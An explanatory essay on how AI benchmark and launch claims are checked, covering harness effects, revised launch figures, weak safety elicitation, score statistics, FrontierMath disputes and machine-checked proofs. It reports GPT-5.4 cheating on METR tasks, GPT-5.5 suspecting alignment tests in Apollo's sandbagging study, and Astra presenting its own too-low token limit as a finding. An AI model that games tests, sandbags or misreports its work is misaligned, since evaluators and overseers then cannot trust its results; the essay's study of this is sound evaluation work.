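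But a model's score also varies between runs of the same setup. Liu and Han note that ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points, and that most harness studies ran each combination of model and harness only once. They therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and a third harness, OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness typically flipped 13% of results between pass and fail, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a gap of more than five points between harnesses in eight of 12 comparisons.

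The exceptions went in both directions. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode doesn't let a model continue an answer that has hit the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. A company that finds a good harness for its own model may therefore be unintentionally testing a rival's model in a bad one.

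Other work also finds that the harness usually matters less than the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in results, the choice of harness 0.3%, and differences between the tasks 32%. The harness had more effect on token use. The model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

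Changing the harness affects model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings from different harnesses agree, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing published research, but 0.15 for a test of web browsing. The web browsing estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.

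These findings are compatible with the Astra case. The popular coding harnesses all let a model see its earlier steps and run code, and its unfinished work stays in the project's files, so it loses little by moving between them. In ARC-AGI-3, the model's reasoning holds nearly everything it has learned about the game, so a harness that discards the reasoning removes information the model needs.

### The figures OpenAI changed after the launch

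OpenAI published its Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it that afternoon with five metrics changed. It then changed some of them again. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

| Result | First version | Later that afternoon | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
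| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent-vulnerability version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

The hallucination rate measures misleading claims by the model about its own abilities. With the first change, Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, stayed at 97.6% throughout. The published scores are consistent with a test of about 40 problems, so Fable 5.1's ten-point drop amounts to about four problems. The table listed Fable at 83% for a time, then at 87.8% again.

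Most of these changes favoured Astra, but Sol's higher ExploitBench score cut Astra's lead on that test. Astra's score of 39% had been about seven times Sol's and was now just over three times as high. The Next Web also noted that two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up.

The harness and its settings explain at least some of the revisions. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the best of the six settings. OpenAI told Forlini that Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. A footnote in the later version of the post instead attributes the gap to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which real customers wouldn't face, although the table gives the lower score of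 5.5%.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few points with the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so the post would give its best estimates. It said it had withdrawn the post for an unrelated reason that it couldn't disclose. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on training data and evaluation, agreed that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies state what they changed. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical, using the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves.

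The archived copies can't show whether OpenAI did this. Noise could easily account for a change of one or two problems, and OpenAI reversed the changes that had favored Astra most. But readers who saw the post that afternoon couldn't tell that the numbers were new, or why.

### Safety claims reverse the incentive

A company that wants to impress customers benefits from strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to get the model's best performance. The incentive reverses when the company wants to show that a model is too weak to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. A low score then supports the company's claim, and a tester can get one by withholding a tool, allowing only one attempt or stopping the model early.

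OpenAI investigated Sol's 7.8% because it seemed too low for such a capable model. A team that gets a reassuringly low score on a test of dangerous skills has less reason to look for a fault in the harness, so it may understate the model's abilities without meaning to.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects examples of weak elicitation in companies' safety reports. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. The evaluator METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, a lead over Anthropic's score for the same model about ten times as large as the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models.

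When other researchers repeated Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still thought Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous cyber skills, but Meta's tests couldn't support that conclusion.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one attempt on such tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, reasoning that developers could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

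Stein-Perlman described the examples as cherry-picked and said that there was too little public information for a systematic study. The examples show that elicitation can completely change a safety result, but not how often it does. The post also criticised companies for not explaining what their scores meant. For instance, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why this fell short of a dangerous level.

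None of the companies replied in the discussion below the post. Anthropic had cautioned in its report that its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman wanted to know why. One reader defended the companies' high thresholds for danger, arguing that tests at the time didn't require long memory or continuous learning and so overstated what models could do in practice. That may justify a high threshold, but a company still needs the model's real score to tell whether the model has crossed it.

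OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of Astra show signs of improvement. The company ran the model without its production safeguards, removed a six-hour time limit from one benchmark, and published SRE-Bench results for both one attempt and four. It concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a danger level in its own safety framework. However, OpenAI wasn't trying to show that Astra was harmless, so the tests don't show how hard it would try to raise a model's score when a low score would let it avoid adding safeguards. Documentation is also still uneven. Reuel and Hardy found that Astra's system card gave barely any detail on the hallucination test and omitted even the number of questions.

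Sol's two ExploitBench scores show how much a single limit can change a score. The 5.5% score makes Astra's improvement look larger in a launch table. In a safety report, it would have made Sol look half as capable of attacking software as OpenAI found it to be with fewer limits.

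## How labs and outside evaluators check a headline score

The most direct way to check a published score is to repeat the test. The rerun has to use the same version of the model under known settings, and the tester has to know how much scores can vary by chance between runs. Developers can do much of this work before they publish, but they need outsiders to supply tasks the developers haven't seen and to make judgements where the developers have a stake in the outcome.

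### Matching the model and the settings

Suppose the developer of Alder, one of the imaginary models from the earlier comparison, announces a score of 80% on a test of 200 questions. A name like "Alder" can cover several versions, as "Llama 4 Maverick" did, so a tester needs to know which version earned the 80% and at what reasoning effort. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark, gives both details when it identifies a sample run as "o4-mini-2025-04-16 with high reasoning effort".

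The right settings depend on the claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives advice for three kinds. To measure the most a model can do, testers should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably choose. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness for both or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent has the resources to carry out.

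A tester who gives a model too little computing power will underrate it. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on a simulated computer network, in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound, since nobody knows where the model would have stopped improving.

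OpenAI asks outside testers to run at least a baseline for its models in Codex, its own coding product. This should keep testers from underrating the models, but OpenAI has an interest in the advice, which gives it a say in how its own models are tested. A tester can address this by publishing a second result from a standard harness.

Developers also change their methods between releases. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged five runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7. Extra runs make a score steadier without raising it on average. But Anthropic also turned on the model's reasoning for Opus 4.6, which could raise the score. Such changes may have ordinary causes. For example, a lab that planned ten runs may lose several to computer faults in the rush before a launch and report the rest.

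### Using tasks the developer hasn't seen

If testers rerun the public questions and also get 80%, they confirm that the developer reported its result correctly. They still don't know whether Alder could answer new questions, because any memorised answers would have helped it in both runs. Held-out tasks solve this problem. They are also the part of a check that most needs an outsider, because if a company hides a test from the team that trains its models, the public has to trust that it did so.

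New tasks are expensive to produce. According to Epoch AI, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so somebody has to pay experts to write and check them. When testers have to reuse public tasks, OpenAI suggests checking whether the model can already give details of each task before it starts work.

Testers also have to keep the model from finding the answers during the test. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes any project history from after the date of the bug report, because that history contains the programmers' own fix.

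### How far two honest scores can differ

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For Alder, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions, or 800.

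The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. A perfect score would have a standard error of zero, although the model might well fail the next question. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 matches 40 right answers on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. The Wilson interval, which works better for extreme scores, gives a range of about 87% to 99.6%.

A score depends partly on luck, both in which questions are chosen and in how the model answers them, since its answers can change from one run to the next. Suppose Alder always gets 140 of the 200 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 40 right half the time, so it averages 80%. If two testers each run it once on these questions, only the 40 uncertain ones can make their scores differ, and the scores will be more than five percentage points apart only about 2% of the time. If each tester instead draws a different 200 questions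 from the same large pool, the scores will be that far apart about 19% of the time.

A five-point gap on identical questions therefore needs an explanation, while the same gap on two different sets of questions may well be noise.

Repeating the test helps with only one kind of luck. With k runs on the same questions, the standard error is

SE = √((B + W/k)/n).

B is the variance of the model's chance of success across questions, and W is the average variance of its answers to a single question. Here B is 0.11 and W is 0.05. Their sum is 0.16, which equals 0.8 × 0.2, so the two formulas agree for one run. Ten runs cut the standard error only from 2.8 points to 2.4. After that, adding questions reduces it far more than adding runs.

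### Reading the transcripts

A score can be steady from run to run and still be wrong. OpenAI wants testers to read a sample of the transcripts from every evaluation and check for five problems. The model may have earned points through a shortcut (reward hacking), been exposed to the answers beforehand, refused some tasks, or done badly on purpose (sandbagging). It may also have failed tasks because they were broken.

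METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shows how much cheating can inflate a score. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's horizon at about 13 hours. People then reviewed the model's successes and found that it had cheated in some of them. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. Rerunning the tests would not have revealed the cheating, because the model could have cheated in the reruns too.

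Transcripts can also weaken a reassuring result. The evaluation group Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model kept answering correctly, which suggests it wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control version. A model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test, so the correct answers are weaker evidence that it wouldn't sandbag in real use.

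Apollo could see this only because OpenAI gives it and METR access to the models' reasoning. The public usually gets at most a summary of that reasoning. A lab can and should read all its own transcripts, but someone also has to decide which successes count as cheating. That decision halved the result in METR's case, and the company that sells the model is poorly placed to make it.

Outside evaluators could run every benchmark that a company plans to quote. The company would give them a nearly final model at least a week before launch, and they would commit in advance to publishing the results. They could run each test in both the company's harness and a standard one. They would still have to confirm that the company released the model they tested, which is hard from outside.

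### How often reported scores hold up

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, with the scores from its own runs. It took the best model from each of eight developers for which it had a result.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
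| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by having the model answer each question many times and counting only its most common answer. Even Maverick's GPQA score did not appear exaggerated, although its Arena score came from a different version of the model.

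The comparison could have missed a small exaggeration, though. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap counts as significant only at about four to six points, so a developer that had added three points to its score would probably not have been caught. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven developers that reported their own scores, six reported a higher number than Epoch AI found, and the reported scores were 1.1 points higher on average across all seven. That could easily be chance. Epoch AI also cautions that it checked one model per developer on one benchmark.

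*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much broader survey, looks less reassuring. It collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

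The two studies are compatible because they compared different things. GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options, so the harness can do little to change a model's score. Epoch AI also ran all its tests the same way. The 181 groups, however, come from many benchmarks, and the reporters often used different prompts, tools and limits. Any of these can move a score by more than 5%, even if nobody made a mistake. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold doesn't account for chance. A difference between reporters' scores also doesn't show which score is right or whether the developer reported the higher one.

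The 51.9% also depends on counting groups rather than pairs of a model and a benchmark. Of the roughly 900 pairs with several reporters, only 7.2%, or about 65, had scores that differed by more than the threshold. A single pair can contain several groups, for instance one for each way of scoring the benchmark, so a few pairs with many disagreements can raise the share of groups.

Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent tests, the highest share of any category, and for 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The 98.2% therefore does not mean that developers' claims make up nearly all of the record. Most of the other results came from outsiders such as leaderboards, and nobody has checked those either. The lack of checking matters most for agents, because their scores depend heavily on the harness and developers are more often the only source.

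### What the published reports leave out

Readers need a test's settings to repeat it, but these are usually missing. Reuel and colleagues looked for a few basic ones, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the results they examined. For tests of agents, the records never included the limits on the agent's work. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' contained none.

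These figures describe a database that draws on leaderboards, test software and volunteers' contributions. A setting that a company disclosed in a footnote may be missing because nobody entered it, though readers would still have to find the footnote.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, companies and other organisations, and they supply a three-page template that developers can fill in. A report that follows the standard explains how the test relates to the actual danger, how the graders scored it, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, how people did on the same tasks, and how the results led to the company's conclusion about risk.

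OpenAI's report on o3's biology tests left out that last item. A developer can fill in the whole template and still have run a weak test, but an outside expert could then see the weakness.

OpenAI's list of what a report should contain is similar but adds the cost of each success. If an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, a success costs $400 on average. A security team that sees only the 5% may conclude that the agent is harmless, even though many attackers could afford $400.

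Missing information can prevent a check altogether. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks and could not reach a verdict on four of them because they came with too little information. It rated one of the others "Verified" and three "Flawed".

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a rerun began in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved slightly more than 25% of FrontierMath, a new benchmark of unpublished problems. Earlier models had scored less than 2%.

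On the same day, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems for Epoch AI hadn't known. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that an Epoch AI contractor complained online and that Tamay Besiroglu, the organisation's associate director, apologised.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of the contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had both the questions and the solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November and received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. Epoch AI admitted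 that the contract would have let it tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Outsiders couldn't verify this, and a company that kept such a promise could still tune a model to the test in other ways. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly. OpenAI hadn't answered Meyer's question about this when the article came out. The access gave OpenAI an opportunity to tune o3 to the test, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did.

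A holdout set is meant to settle such doubts. Epoch AI planned a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising the set when it published its clarification, so nobody could have used the finished set to check the 25% score at launch.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. If both tests had around 300 problems, the 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's is about five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

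There were several better explanations. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports Epoch AI's suggestions that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. Epoch AI had also used an updated edition of the benchmark. The public model was also different. According to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, OpenAI said it had tuned the public o3 for speed, and the version tested in December used more computing power. OpenAI's December results had included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later found, but people remembered the 25%.

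Epoch AI's 10% was therefore the better guide to what customers got in April. The 25% may have been a fair measure of what the unreleased December version could do with far more computing power. To find out how much each difference contributed, someone would need access to that version and would have to change one difference at a time.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access in future. It now states on its FrontierMath page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It also gives the full prompt, a link to the code, and the token limits. A model may use up to a million tokens on a problem and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. A developer whose own score is higher can use these details to check whether a specific setting explains the difference.

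### When the answer key is wrong

Outside testers also make mistakes. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Epoch AI had previously known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, mainly because nobody had looked hard enough. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* had cautiously assumed errors in 10%.

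Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left the rankings broadly similar. When the answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem loses a point, so the error distorts the scores more than the rankings. Both of o3's disputed results came from uncorrected versions of the benchmark and were probably somewhat too low.

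MMLU, the large multiple-choice exam whose scores companies quoted at launches for years, has the same problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated, from a sample rechecked by experts, that about 6.5% of its questions contain an error. Some have a wrong answer in the key, while others are unclear or have more than one right answer. If the key were wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that knew every answer would score 95%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing the mistakes, so small differences between models near the top of such a test mean very little.

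Strong models can help find these errors. Suppose a model's answers differ from the human solutions on five of 50 physics problems, so it scores 90%. If experts recheck those five and find that the model was right on three, they can correct the answer key, and the model's score rises to 96%.

Checking an answer key can bias the score if graders recheck only the answers they marked wrong. They will find correct answers that were marked wrong but miss incorrect answers that were marked right, so the score can only go up. A fair recheck also covers a sample of the answers marked right.

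### What new tasks add

An AI system can also repeat its score on the original kind of task but score far lower on another. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission's complaint, independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, barely better than chance.

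The commission alleged that the tool's underlying model was trained to classify academic writing, but that Workado told customers it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Anyone who checked the tool only on academic writing could have missed the problem. The settlement bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence. No court ruled on the allegations.

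Epoch AI has run a similar test using its own work, which it can judge better than most outsiders could. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, such as graphic design and planning research. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help. Staff graded the results by the same standard they apply to each other's work.

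Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the required points. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still consider this a failure, because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if it had come from a colleague. In one experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An exam question would rarely expose this mistake, because the examiner has already designed the experiment.

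Epoch AI published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The two score about the same on the index Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, so the index would have given a customer no reason to prefer either.

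The test covers a small number of tasks from a single employer, and the models might rank differently at a law firm or a hospital. Epoch AI's choice of tasks also lowers the average score. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the score then understates how much of the job they can already do.

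## Checking claims about models the public cannot use

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced several of their most striking results from models they hadn't released. Outsiders couldn't rerun the companies' tests, as Epoch AI had done with o3, because they didn't have access to the models. They could still check what a model had produced if the company published it. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, but checking a new protein requires making it in a laboratory and testing it. Companies have also announced discoveries without describing them, which leaves outsiders with very little to check.

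### A proof that a computer can check

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a known series at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without a break.

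Nobody has to read a whole Lean proof to trust it, because Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. People check that the statement is right, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof follows from the axioms. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how the statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its natural numbers, which include zero, and this makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but much easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because a model can prove it and the code will pass.

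Xena therefore recommends four checks on AI-written Lean code. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Alpöge's proof had passed them all. The theorem's statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Finally, several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

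The last step needs several checkers because a kernel can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike that year in newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner hadn't seen a model do this unless asked. Breitner had just written a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

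*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the files and commands for repeating the checks. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and checked the whole proof in just over three minutes on a powerful machine. Sutherland, who works at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's own product helped to check Anthropic's result, but this matters less because others can repeat the work. Alpöge's proof shrank quickly. A version with 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

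Some machine-checked proofs deserve less confidence than this one. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is famously long. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

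### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use for digital signatures. Each curve came from a seed, a string of 20 bytes, and the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. According to the best-known story, which Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) retells, an NSA employee made the seeds from a joke about deserving a raise.

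The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty in 2023 for the origin of five of the seeds. Anthropic staff claimed it in October 2026 with an answer from an internal version of Claude. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes checking this with a newly written program. For the widely used curve P-256, the program starts the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. It takes 20 bytes at a time and tries each set as a seed. The 1,842nd set is the published seed. The same procedure, with other times from 1997 and 1998, gives the seeds of the other four curves.

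The result can't be a coincidence. Those two years contain about 63 million seconds, and none of the five seeds was further along than the 7,026th set, so a search of this kind covers roughly 440 billion candidates. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance of such a search finding a particular one by luck is less than one in 10³⁶. Valsorda didn't need access to the model or an account of how it had worked to check the result, because NIST had published the seeds 26 years earlier and Anthropic couldn't have adjusted them to fit.

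The answer also makes a backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in those two years, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) seeds to choose from, far fewer than the roughly 2⁷⁰ choices required by the best-known proposal for planting a weakness. The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason why the others are missing.

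### 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an internal model. They fall into 372 groups, one for each problem the model had solved or made progress on. Mathematicians have to check which papers are correct. To judge how capable the model is, people also need to know how many problems it attempted.

*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on the project's public files, that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases in another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. That figure may leave out failed attempts. The last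 column below assumes that each failed attempt took the same amount.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Share of 4,000 problems | Computing time per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% | 32 hours |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% | 51 hours |

Without the figure of 4,000 problems tried, readers would know only that the model had produced 372 remarkable results. OpenAI could have published the same list after trying 400 problems, for a success rate of 93%, or 40,000, for a rate below 1%. A mathematician considering whether to give the model a problem would decide differently in each case. The cost of each success also depends on the number of attempts. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 per result. If failures cost as much as successes, including them raises the cost per success to about $1,100 to $11,000.

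Solving 9.3% of a set of open research problems is extraordinary, since most mathematicians would be proud to solve one. Leech and colleagues also point out that this rate is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Rates on open problems depend heavily on the choice of problems, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model got worse.

The figures are less informative about the most famous results. Constantin reported that two of them did not follow the standard procedure. One was a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where it would have none if the Riemann hypothesis is true. This was a major step, though Alpöge's full proof superseded it six weeks later. Leech and colleagues infer that the partial proof took far more than three hours of computing. The other was a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one family of shapes. Someone who read about these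 two results and then about the three-hour average could easily misjudge how much computing such a result takes.

Correctness is also harder to settle here than for the Riemann proof. Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but by Xena's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that had any didn't even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a weaker result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Xena's author suspected that the company had published before all the code was ready. In mid-November, nobody had put many of the other papers through all four checks, though Xena's author saw no reason to expect them to fail.

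The rest of the papers need human readers to check them. OpenAI warned that they might contain errors, and on 7 October it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had Lean code. They make up only 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but that figure includes only errors found within a day. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of another 14 papers that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for mathematics at this level.

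The withdrawals also show how one mistake can spread when papers build on each other. One of the most important papers in the batch concerns whether any algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would invalidate the proof.

### Proteins that a laboratory has to test

Computers cannot yet confirm that a new protein will bind to its target, so someone has to make the protein and measure whether it binds. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models could design proteins through reasoning and code, without specialised biology models. Laboratory tests had found signs of binding for all five targets.

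According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and picked which candidates to test, and OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 15% if the designs are treated as independent.

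The success rate again depends on the choice of denominator. It is 11% when counted by design and five out of five when counted by target. Anthropic counted by target when it reported strong candidates for nine of 14 proteins at the launch of Fable 5, so readers can't compare the two companies' headline figures. Counting by target also hides how uneven the results were. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), reports 18 successes for one target and eight, five, three and one for the others. If the single success on the last target turned out to be a measurement error, OpenAI would have succeeded on four targets instead of five.

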